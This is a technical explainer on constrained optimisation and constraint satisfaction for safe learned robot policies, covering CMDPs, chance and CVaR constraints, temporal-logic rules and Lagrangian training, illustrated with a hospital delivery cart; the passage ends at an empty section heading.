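# Constrained optimisation and constraint satisfaction for safe learned robot behaviour

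## Learned robot policies and the limits placed on them

In robotics, constrained optimisation means choosing the behaviour that does a task as well as possible within limits that an engineer has written as mathematical conditions. Constraint satisfaction only requires finding a behaviour that meets all the conditions. Both ideas are older than robot learning, and engineers have long used them to plan the motion of machines whose mechanics they could write as equations.

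Robot learning gives constrained optimisation and constraint satisfaction a new use. Many robots now get their behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts a neural network, using recorded data or trial and error, until the network turns what the robot senses into useful motor commands. Because nobody writes the network's rules line by line, engineers cannot read through them to check that the robot will stop for a person. But they can state that limit separately from the task, then train, filter or test the network against it.

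### The basic terms, on a delivery cart

A cart carries meals down a hospital corridor to a person waiting at the far end. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second.

The *state* is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For the cart two numbers will do: the gap $d$ to the person, in metres, and the speed $v$. The *action* is the command the robot gives its motors, here an acceleration $a$, which can go no lower than $-1$ because of the brakes. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes when the robot takes an action. If the cart gets a new command every $\Delta$ seconds, then

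$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}a_k\Delta^2, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + a_k\Delta .$$

Under full braking from 2 m/s, the cart covers 1.5 metres in the first second and 0.5 metres in the next, so it needs 2 metres to stop. From a speed of $v$ m/s, it needs $v^2/2$ metres, so halving the speed quarters the distance. Real dynamics usually also include some randomness, such as a slippery patch of floor.

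A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A simple policy for the cart could be to brake fully once the gap has shrunk to $v^2/2$ and otherwise drive on at up to 2 m/s. A learned policy instead uses a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights.

The remaining terms describe what people want from the policy. The *reward* is the number that training tries to make large, and it stands for success at the task: so many points for a delivered meal, say, less one point for every second on the way. The *cost* is a separate number that counts or measures unsafe events, such as collisions. A *constraint* is a condition the behaviour must meet, however much reward the robot loses by meeting it. For the cart it is $d \ge 0$, since a negative gap would mean that the cart had driven into the person. (A real design would add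 a margin.)

Constrained methods measure collisions separately from reward because a single score lets a policy trade safety for speed. If a cart loses one point per second and 50 points per collision, shoving past somebody to save a minute leaves it ten points ahead. A larger penalty only raises the amount of time a collision must save to be worthwhile, whereas a constraint rules out the trade, at least in theory.

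### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The robot, or more often a simulation of it, starts with roughly random actions. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in the same states. It tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Some algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the total discounted reward still to come from each state, and pick actions that lead to high values. Others adjust the policy directly, and many do both.

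Learning is attractive because nobody has to supply the dynamics in advance. The drawback is that, to find out what works, the learner has to take actions that are not the best it knows of and that may be unsafe. For example, a cart that has never come close to a person has no data on what happens when it does. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) identifies this need to explore as a long-standing obstacle to safety during learning.

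Imitation needs no score. A person steers the robot through the task, often by remote control, while a computer records what the robot observed and what the person made it do. Training then adjusts the network until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the quantity that training should make small as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big],$$

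where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $a_t$ the action the person took at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ everything the robot had observed up to then, and $l$ the instruction in words. The average runs over the recorded demonstrations. If the network gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3.

This formula has no term for safety. If the people who drove the demonstration carts always braked early, the network will probably brake early too in similar corridors. But it has no example of how to respond to a child running out of a side door unless a demonstration includes one.

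Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn this way. A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Li and colleagues describe its usual parts as an encoder that turns images into numerical features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into motor commands. Developers first train the image and language parts on internet data, then train the model on robot demonstrations. One major collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. A VLA receives pixels, and sometimes the positions of the robot's own joints, rather than the state itself. A cart controlled by a VLA would have no reading of $d$ unless somebody added a sensor for it.

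### Learned policies on working machines

Most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), which puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million. But learned policies have also reached factories. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced as the company's most capable. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, described a trial of it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots from Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

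The trial was a proof of concept, but the logistics company GXO aims to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

A 96% success rate is good for a humanoid on a live production line, but it counts finished tasks, so even 100% would not show that the robot is safe. A robot can fail without hurting anyone, by dropping a bracket or putting it in the wrong slot. It can also place the bracket correctly after swinging an elbow through the space where a worker's head was a moment earlier. A robot with a 96% success rate could therefore cause no dangerous events at all, or one in every attempt.

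A trial in which nobody came within reach of the robots would provide no evidence about how they behave around people, whatever the score. As 凤凰网 noted, Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long the trial ran. A score of 96% could come from 24 out of 25 attempts or 9,600 out of 10,000.

A robot with a low error rate can still make many mistakes if it acts often. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which comes to 100 mistakes a day. The number a hospital could tolerate depends on the kind of mistake, so someone has to define which mistakes are dangerous and count those separately.

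### A common problem statement

Brunke and colleagues offer a standard way to write this separation down. Their review covers work from control theory, where engineers usually start from a model of the machine, and from reinforcement learning, where they usually start from data. Both fit one template, with a dynamics model $f$, an objective $J$ and a set of constraints $c$. Slightly simplified, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

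$$\min_{\pi}\; J(x_0,\dots,x_N,\,u_0,\dots,u_{N-1})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k,u_k,w_k), \quad u_k = \pi_k(x_k), \quad c_k(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0 .$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, $w_k$ is a random disturbance, and $N$ is the number of steps. For the cart, $x$ is the pair $(d, v)$, $u$ is the acceleration, $J$ might be the time to delivery, and $c = -d$, so $c \le 0$ is equivalent to $d \ge 0$. The condition on $c$ can be absolute, hold with a stated probability, or only be encouraged during training.

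The word "cost" has two separate meanings in this field. Control engineers call $J$ the "cost function", which measures how badly the robot does the task and is the reward with its sign reversed. "Cost" can also refer to unsafe events, which belong with $c$ in the template.

What makes this a *learning* problem is that the engineer may know any of the three components only in part. Brunke and colleagues split each into a piece known beforehand and a piece that has to come from data; for the dynamics,

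$$f = \bar f + \hat f,$$

with $\bar f$ the prior model and $\hat f$ whatever it leaves out. A safe learning method then takes the prior knowledge, together with recorded states, actions, task costs and constraint values, and returns a policy.

Even a small unknown can matter. Suppose a heavy load or a wet floor cuts the cart's braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s². From top speed, the cart then needs 2.5 metres to stop. If its policy is based on the old figure and it starts to brake 2 metres out, it reaches the person at about 0.9 m/s. The objective can also be uncertain, for example in how to weigh a minute's delay against a cold lunch. So can the constraints, when the designers have not thought of everything that people in the building would object to.

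The template is limited, particularly for camera-driven robots, because Brunke and colleagues assume that the robot can measure its state, if noisily, and set aside the problem of estimating it. For a VLA, estimating the state is a large part of the difficulty. A proof that the cart keeps $d \ge 0$ gives little assurance if the cart mistakes a person in a white coat for a white wall.

### The best permitted behaviour, or any permitted behaviour

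The template is a constrained optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the best policy among those the constraints permit. In constraint satisfaction, any permitted policy is acceptable, which is mathematically equivalent to making $J$ a constant so that all permitted policies tie.

A *feasible* behaviour is one that satisfies every stated constraint, but it can still be useless. In the cart example, the cart starts 20 metres from the person, already moving at 2 m/s. The fastest permitted behaviour is to hold that speed for 18 metres and then brake as hard as possible, which takes 11 seconds. Approaching at 0.5 m/s also meets the constraint but takes about 40 seconds. The cart also meets the constraint if it brakes in time and then stays parked, never delivering anything.

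Engineers who want to use constraint satisfaction therefore include the task among the conditions. If the cart must arrive within 30 seconds, parking and creeping no longer qualify, but slowing to 1 m/s still does, with several seconds to spare. If the cart must arrive within 10 seconds, no behaviour qualifies. It is much better to learn this from the mathematics than from a cart that breaks one of the conditions without warning. The engineer then has to relax the deadline or buy a faster cart.

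The choice between optimisation and constraint satisfaction depends on whether some behaviours that meet the conditions are better than others. Optimisation suits a warehouse that earns money per parcel. For an emergency stop, or a requirement that a regulator will mark as pass or fail, any behaviour that meets the conditions will usually do. Satisfaction is also more cautious when people don't fully trust the objective or the model, because the best permitted behaviour tends to lie at the edge of the constraints. The 11-second cart stops with no gap left, so on the wet floor it hits the person. A cart that approaches at 1 m/s and starts braking a full metre away stops with room to spare, even on the wet floor.

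### When a limit can act

An engineer can enforce a constraint at three points. During *training*, the algorithm can take the constraint into account as it adjusts the weights, so that the finished policy tends to respect it. This adds no computation when the robot acts, since the network itself outputs better commands. But in the literature that Brunke and colleagues reviewed, reinforcement learning without a prior model mostly encouraged safe behaviour and did not guarantee it.

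At *run time*, a separate component can check each command before it reaches the motors and replace the unsafe ones. For the cart, this could be a few lines of code that brake whenever the gap shrinks to the stopping distance, whatever the network outputs. Such a component needs a model of the dynamics and a reliable reading of the state, and it must work within milliseconds. Not every run-time safeguard guarantees safety. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering their operating area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

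*Before use*, engineers can check the finished policy, either by mathematical proof or by running it many times and counting violations, and refuse to deploy it if it fails. The check does not change the policy's behaviour, and it applies only to the network they examined and the conditions they assumed. A cart that gets new network weights or new brakes therefore needs a new check.

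## What a safety constraint can require

A rule that a delivery cart must not run into people can be applied more or less strictly. A hospital might require a low average number of contacts, a low chance of any contact during a delivery, or no contact at all. A policy can meet one of these requirements and completely fail another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations and shows which can replace which.

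### Limits on an average

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a robot acting step by step. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $\xi$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, with $s_k$ the state and $a_k$ the action at step $k$, the problem is

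$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^k\, c(s_k,a_k)\Big]\le \xi .$$

The cost lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_c$ discounts later costs just as $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all episodes that policy $\pi$ could produce, weighted by their probability. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

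Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the robot is in the unsafe set $U$ and 0 otherwise. The constraint then limits expected visits to the unsafe set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^k\,\mathbb{1}(s_k\in U)\Big]\le \xi ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Without discounting, the left-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps per episode.

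Two policies can average the same number of unsafe steps and still behave very differently. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Policy A enters the unsafe set in 1 episode out of 100 and stays there for 100 steps, while policy B enters it in every episode for a single step. Policy A averages $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ unsafe step per episode and policy B averages $1 \times 1 = 1$, so both satisfy a limit of $\xi = 1$. But the chance of a violation during an episode is 1% for A and 100% for B. If the cart takes ten steps a second, A pins somebody against a wall for ten seconds in one delivery out of 100, while B brushes against somebody for a tenth of a second in every delivery.

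A third formulation limits the average cost at each step separately, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_k,a_k)]\le\xi_k$ for every $k$. This prevents a policy from concentrating its cost at one point in the episode, but the constraint still averages over episodes.

### Limits on a probability

A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_k\in U \text{ for at least one } k\big)\le\delta .$$

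With $\delta = 1\%$, policy A satisfies the joint constraint and policy B violates it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this constraint with a weaker one that only requires $\mathbb{P}(s_k\in U)\le\delta$ at each step separately. If policy B's unsafe step is equally likely to fall anywhere in the episode, its chance of being unsafe at any given step is 0.1%, so it meets a per-step limit of 1% even though every episode includes an unsafe step.

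A limit on expected visits can still guarantee a joint chance constraint if it is tight enough. Let $M$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If there is no violation, $M=0$, and if there is one, $M\ge1$. So $\mathbb{1}(M\ge1)$ is never larger than $M$, and taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(M\ge 1)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbb{1}(M\ge 1)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_k\in U).$$

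Any policy with at most $\delta$ expected unsafe steps has at most a $\delta$ chance of a violation, so a limit on expected unsafe steps can replace a limit on the chance of a violation. Wachi and colleagues call this replacement a conservative approximation. Every policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one, but the new limit may rule out some policies that meet the original.

How conservative it is depends on how long violations last. Since

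$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]=\mathbb{P}_\pi(M\ge1)\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[M\mid M\ge1],$$

the bound overstates the chance of a violation by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has any. For policy B the factor is 1 and the bound is exact. For policy A it is 100, and the bound says only that the chance of a violation is at most 100%. To pass a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps, A would have to cut its violations from 1 episode in 100 to 1 in 10,000, even though it already meets a 1% chance constraint. The bound is therefore of little use for failures that persist, such as a humanoid that falls and stays down.

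Ending the episode at the first violation removes the problem, because $M$ can then never exceed 1 and the two sides are equal. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a more general version, which assigns a single cost of 1 to any episode whose total cost exceeds a limit. The expected value of this new cost is exactly the probability of exceeding the limit, so a chance constraint is technically a CMDP constraint with an unusual cost.

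If engineers use the tightened limit anyway, they lose some reward. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bounded this loss. Let $P^*$ be the best reward under the joint chance constraint and $\hat P$ the best under the tightened average. If the policy class is rich enough to represent any policy, then

$$0\le P^*-\hat P\le \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{H-1}{H},$$

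where $\hat\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, or the price in reward of tightening the limit slightly. The loss is small when the constraint is easy to satisfy. It can be large when safety and the task conflict.

Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because a violation late in the episode hardly counts. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the limit on discounted unsafe steps is $\delta$ times the average discount weight, the guaranteed chance of violation rises from $\delta$ to

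$$\delta\cdot\frac1H\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^{-k}.$$

Their humanoid's policy acts 50 times a second in ten-second episodes, which makes 500 steps. At that length a discount of 0.999 multiplies $\delta$ by about 1.3, but a discount of 0.99 multiplies it by about 30, so a limit meant to guarantee 1% would guarantee only 30%. (This is an upper bound. Mestres and colleagues found that their robots were safer in practice than the theory promised.)

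### Limits that hold with certainty

The remaining formulations of Wachi, Shen and Sui require something to happen with probability 1. One bounds the total cost of every episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^k\,c(s_k,a_k)\le\xi\Big)=1 .$$

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A limit on average energy use would not ensure this, since a car that uses 90% of a charge on an average trip may run out on a cold day.

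A stricter kind of constraint applies at every step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c(s_k,a_k)\le\xi\big)=1\quad\text{for every }k .$$

The last formulation replaces $\xi$ with a limit $\xi_k$ that can change from step to step, as a speed limit does when the cart turns from an empty corridor into a ward.

A changing limit can also express a limit on the total. Suppose a battery holds 10 units and the car has used 3 and then 4. Its next step may use at most 3. In general, let $\eta_k$ be the remaining budget, which starts at $\eta_0=\xi$ and changes by

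$$\eta_{k+1}=\frac{\eta_k-c(s_k,a_k)}{\gamma_c}.$$

Because costs are never negative, the total stays within $\xi$ exactly when each step's cost stays within $\eta_k$. Of the three formulations whose limits must hold with certainty, the one whose limit changes from step to step therefore covers the other two.

Wachi and colleagues use the same algebra to turn a limit on the expected total cost into limits on the expected cost of each step. These limits depend on the expected remaining budget, which, unlike the charge left in a car's battery, cannot be read from a gauge. It depends on what the policy does across all possible episodes, so an engineer cannot write the limits down before training. The conversion also leaves the set of acceptable policies unchanged, so A and B both still pass.

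In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) favour limits that hold with certainty at every step for machines such as Mars rovers, where a single violation can end the mission. They also point out that the robot may reach a state in which no action is permitted. If every available action has a safety cost of 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the constraint cannot be met. The delivery cart is in this position when it is travelling at 2 m/s with a person 1 metre ahead, since it needs 2 metres to stop. To guarantee that the constraint is met at every step, the robot must therefore stay out of such states, which is the purpose of invariant safe sets.

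### Limits on the worst outcomes

A chance constraint ignores how bad a violation is. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, illustrate this with two options. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. A constraint that allows at most a 30% chance of the cost exceeding 1.99 rejects the first option and accepts the second.

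*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes the size of the cost into account. It is roughly the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, used it to constrain a decision process. With $C$ as an episode's total cost, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}\le\xi .$$

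Majumdar and Pavone, like some others, use $\alpha$ for the 95% of outcomes outside the worst 5%. In their example with $\alpha=30\%$, CVaR is about 2.7 for the first option and 6.7 billion for the second.

Among the worst 5% of policy A's episodes, one in five has 100 unsafe steps and the rest have none, so the CVaR is 20. For policy B it is 1. B therefore satisfies a CVaR limit of 1 and A violates it, the reverse of the result under the joint chance constraint. Which policy is safer depends on the harm. B is safer if touching a person for a tenth of a second is only annoying, but A is safer if the cart carries a hot tray and any contact can burn.

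Tangri and Calliess note that a policy which keeps CVaR within $\xi$ also has at most an $\alpha$ chance of a cost above $\xi$. CVaR is thus another conservative replacement for a chance constraint. They propose a still more conservative one that needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. It rests on Cantelli's inequality,

$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge\mu+\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}\quad\text{for }\lambda>0.$$

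The number of unsafe steps under policy A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99. The inequality gives an upper bound of about 4% on the probability of at least 50 unsafe steps, while the true probability is 1%.

Assuming a convenient distribution can be much worse than using a loose bound. According to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), one established method computes CVaR by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution, which can fail when rare costs are very large. For policy A, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives an average of about 27 unsafe steps in the worst 1% of episodes, but the true average is 100.

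CVaR can give inconsistent results when a robot makes decisions over time. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case in which a plan exceeds the risk limit at the start, yet meets it in every state the robot could reach one step later. Applying the risk measure step by step, from the end of the task backwards, removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is harder to interpret than "the average of the worst 5%".

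### Rules about order and timing

Some requirements are awkward to state as a sum of costs. For example, a cart that has visited an isolation ward must not enter the kitchen until someone has disinfected it. *Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic: $\square p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, $\lozenge p$ means that it holds now or at some later step, and $p\;\mathcal{U}\;q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ becomes true. After a visit to the isolation ward, the kitchen rule is

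$$(\neg\,\text{in kitchen})\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\text{disinfected},$$

and the rule against collisions is $\square(d\ge0)$, where $d$ is the gap to the person.

Training still requires numbers, so *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assigns a cost of 0 to each state that satisfies the formula and 1 to each state that does not. An episode's total cost is then zero exactly when no state breaks the rule. This works directly for collisions, but for the kitchen rule the cart's position is not enough, because a clean cart and a contaminated one can stand in the same doorway. The engineer has to add a yes-or-no record of contamination to the state, much as the energy limit needed a record of the remaining charge.

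Rules with $\lozenge$ need extra care. "The cart eventually stops after an alarm" is not broken at any particular moment, because the cart could still stop later. A deadline, such as stopping within three seconds, makes a violation detectable.

### Encouraged, probable and guaranteed safety

Brunke and colleagues sort constraints into three levels by how firmly they hold. At the highest level, $c_k\le0$ is guaranteed at every step. At the middle level, each constraint holds with a stated probability, defined separately for each step. At the lowest level, safety is only encouraged, either by a penalty for exceeding the limit or by a bound on the expected total cost.

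The formulations that hold with certainty belong to the guaranteed level, joint chance constraints to the probable level, and constraints on expected totals to the encouraged level. CVaR, which Brunke and colleagues do not list, fits best at the probable level because a CVaR constraint implies a chance constraint. A temporal logic rule can belong to any level, since it specifies what should happen but not how reliably.

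| Requirement | Level | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 expected unsafe step per episode | Encouraged | Meets (1) | Meets (1) |
| At most a 1% chance of being unsafe at each step | Probable | Meets (about 0.1%) | Meets (0.1%) |
| At most a 1% chance of any unsafe step in an episode | Probable | Meets (1%) | Fails (100%) |
| At most 1 unsafe step on average in the worst 5% of episodes | Probable | Fails (20) | Meets (1) |
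| Never more than 1 unsafe step in an episode | Guaranteed | Fails (up to 100) | Meets (1) |
| No unsafe step at all | Guaranteed | Fails | Fails |

The per-step figures assume that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode.

A higher level does not always mean a safer robot. Policy B meets a guaranteed limit even though it touches somebody in every delivery, because that limit allows one unsafe step. The size of the limit matters as much as the level. A constraint that keeps the expected total of unsafe steps to at most 0.01 is classed only as "encouraged", but by the inequality above it ensures that an episode has at least a 99% chance of no violation.

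### Does a limit on expected cost express safety?

The most common safety constraint is a limit on expected cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues list 22 representative works that use it, compared with four that use joint chance constraints. The best argument for it is that it is practical to estimate and optimise. Averaging the total cost over episodes gives an estimate of the expected cost, and the methods that improve expected reward can also reduce expected cost.

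Probabilities have been harder to train on. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on cumulative costs because they had no formula for how the probability of staying safe changes with the policy's weights. Chen and colleagues have since supplied one, but training is still difficult in practice. When Mestres and colleagues constrained the probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the cost signal was so sparse. They switched to a cumulative cost that also rises slightly as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set, so the robot gets some warning before a violation. Tangri and Calliess show that estimates of violation probabilities and of CVaR also become unstable as the permitted violations become rarer.

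Another argument is that a limit has to allow some risk. Majumdar and Pavone write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". The delivery cart can't be guaranteed to avoid someone who steps out 1 metre ahead of it unless it always moves slowly enough to stop within that distance.

These arguments justify accepting a nonzero risk and using a cost that is easy to learn from, but they do not justify choosing the average as the quantity to limit. Averaging also does not make rare disasters easier to measure. Policy A has a 37% chance of committing no violation in 100 episodes, in which case its estimated cost is zero. Estimating its average number of unsafe steps to within about 10% takes roughly 10,000 episodes, the same number as estimating its probability of violation. Estimation is easier when the cost varies in ordinary episodes, as a penalty for driving too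 close does.

The main objection to using an average is that good episodes can offset terrible ones. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car's average behaviour is not to crash. An average can also hide frequent small violations. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can meet an expected-cost limit while violating safety in every episode, as policy B does.

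A policy can also meet a limit on an average by making some people safer and others less safe. Suppose a hospital allows one contact per 100 deliveries, and the cart makes half its deliveries on a ward with wide corridors and half on a narrow ward where patients use walking frames. The cart could have no contacts on the first ward and two per 100 deliveries on the second, and still meet the limit. If hurrying through the narrow ward earns more reward, training will tend to produce this behaviour. A chance constraint over all deliveries has the same flaw, because a probability is an average over episodes. A CMDP can include a separate limit for each ward or group of patients to address this, but someone has to identify the groups first.

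An expected-cost limit works well for harms that are individually tolerable but add up, such as wear on a joint or noise at night. For contact that could injure someone, it is adequate only if engineers set it low enough to bound the chance of any contact, and set it separately for the people who would otherwise bear most of the risk.

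## Training a policy to keep its expected cost under a limit

A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a single number, but a CMDP has at least two, a reward to maximise and a cost to keep under a limit. Lagrangian training combines them by multiplying the cost by a weight and subtracting the result from the reward. It trains the policy on this combined number and keeps adjusting the weight until the policy respects the limit.

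### Pricing the cost

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $\xi$ for the limit. The price $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier, joins them in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\xi\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Training repeats a short loop. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates its reward and cost. It then adjusts the network's weights to increase $L$ while holding the price fixed, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward. Finally it updates the price:

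$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-\xi)\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy's expected cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier cannot go below zero because a negative value would reward the robot for unsafe events.

Suppose a hospital cart can reach a ward by two routes. The fast route, through a waiting room, earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 4. The slow route, along a service corridor, earns 6 at no cost. The limit on expected cost is 1. If the cart takes the fast route with probability $p$, then

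$$J_r=6+4p,\qquad J_c=4p .$$

The limit allows $p$ to be at most ¼, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average. A cart that always makes the same choice has to take the slow route, which earns 6 and incurs no cost. Random choice helps because the limit applies to the average cost, so the cart can take the fast route just often enough to reach the limit.

The Lagrange multiplier for this solution is 1, which means that each extra unit of permitted cost adds one unit of reward. For example, if the hospital raised the limit from 1 to 1.1, the cart could take the fast route 27.5% of the time and earn a reward of 7.1.

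### Why a fixed penalty falls short

A fixed penalty per unit of cost cannot work in the route example. With a penalty of 0.9, the fast route scores $10-3.6=6.4$ against 6 for the slow one, so training produces a cart that always takes the fast route and exceeds the limit fourfold. With a penalty of 1.1, the fast route scores 5.6, and the cart never takes it. At exactly 1, both routes score 6, so every mixture of the two scores the same, including always taking the fast route. Nothing in the training signal then favours taking the fast route a quarter of the time over any other share.

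A fixed penalty can work when behaviour varies smoothly. Suppose the cart could also take intermediate routes, and a route with expected cost $c$ earned a reward of $6+2\sqrt c$. A penalty of 1 would then make $c=1$ the unique best choice, with a reward of 8. But a penalty of 0.5 would give a cost of 4, and a penalty of 2 would give a cost of 0.25. The engineer therefore has to know the right penalty beforehand, which usually requires having already solved the constrained problem.

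Simulated robots are about as sensitive to the penalty coefficient. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, with a safety cost for leaving a narrower zone. The robot incurred very high safety costs when the coefficient was 1, but when it was 5 the robot stayed safe and never learned to earn any reward.

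The argument against penalties is that their weights are hard to choose. When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to squat without dropping its hips too low, ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method in both safety and performance. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

### Why the price oscillates

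Adjusting the price automatically removes the guesswork but introduces a delay. Take the cart again, start with a price of 0 and a step size of 0.3, and suppose that each round of training finds the best route at the current price:

| Round | Price | Best route | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Slow | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Slow | 0 | 1.2 |
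| 5 | 1.2 | Slow | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | 1.8 |

Rounds 2 to 5 now repeat forever. Over one cycle the cart takes the fast route once in four rounds, so its average cost is 1 and its average reward is 7, exactly the optimum. But no single round produces the optimal policy. Stopping after round 5 gives an overcautious cart, and stopping after round 6 gives one whose cost is four times the limit. A smaller step size keeps the Lagrange multiplier closer to 1, but the cart still switches between routes. One remedy is to save the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each delivery.

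A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, so in real training the cost swings up and down instead of jumping. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe a similar cause, a lag between the policy and its multiplier. The policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small, and by the time the multiplier catches up, it is large enough to make the policy overcautious.

Achiam and colleagues saw the lag in their four-legged robot. Under Lagrangian training, it roughly kept to the limit until around the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting with a very high multiplier does not always solve this. In simpler environments, an initial multiplier of 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but could badly reduce its reward. The multiplier can also fall during training and then be too low when the robot discovers a new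 behaviour.

The method of Belouadah and colleagues adds a temporary surcharge to the price. While the policy exceeds the limit, the effective price is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\kappa\,\frac{J_c(\pi)-\xi}{\lVert\nabla J_c(\pi)\rVert^2},$$

and once the policy is back within the limit the price returns to $\lambda$. The constant $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressively to correct. The gradient $\nabla J_c$ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the network's weights. Where the response is strong, a gentle correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. Where it is weak, the policy needs a harder push.

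### When pricing loses nothing

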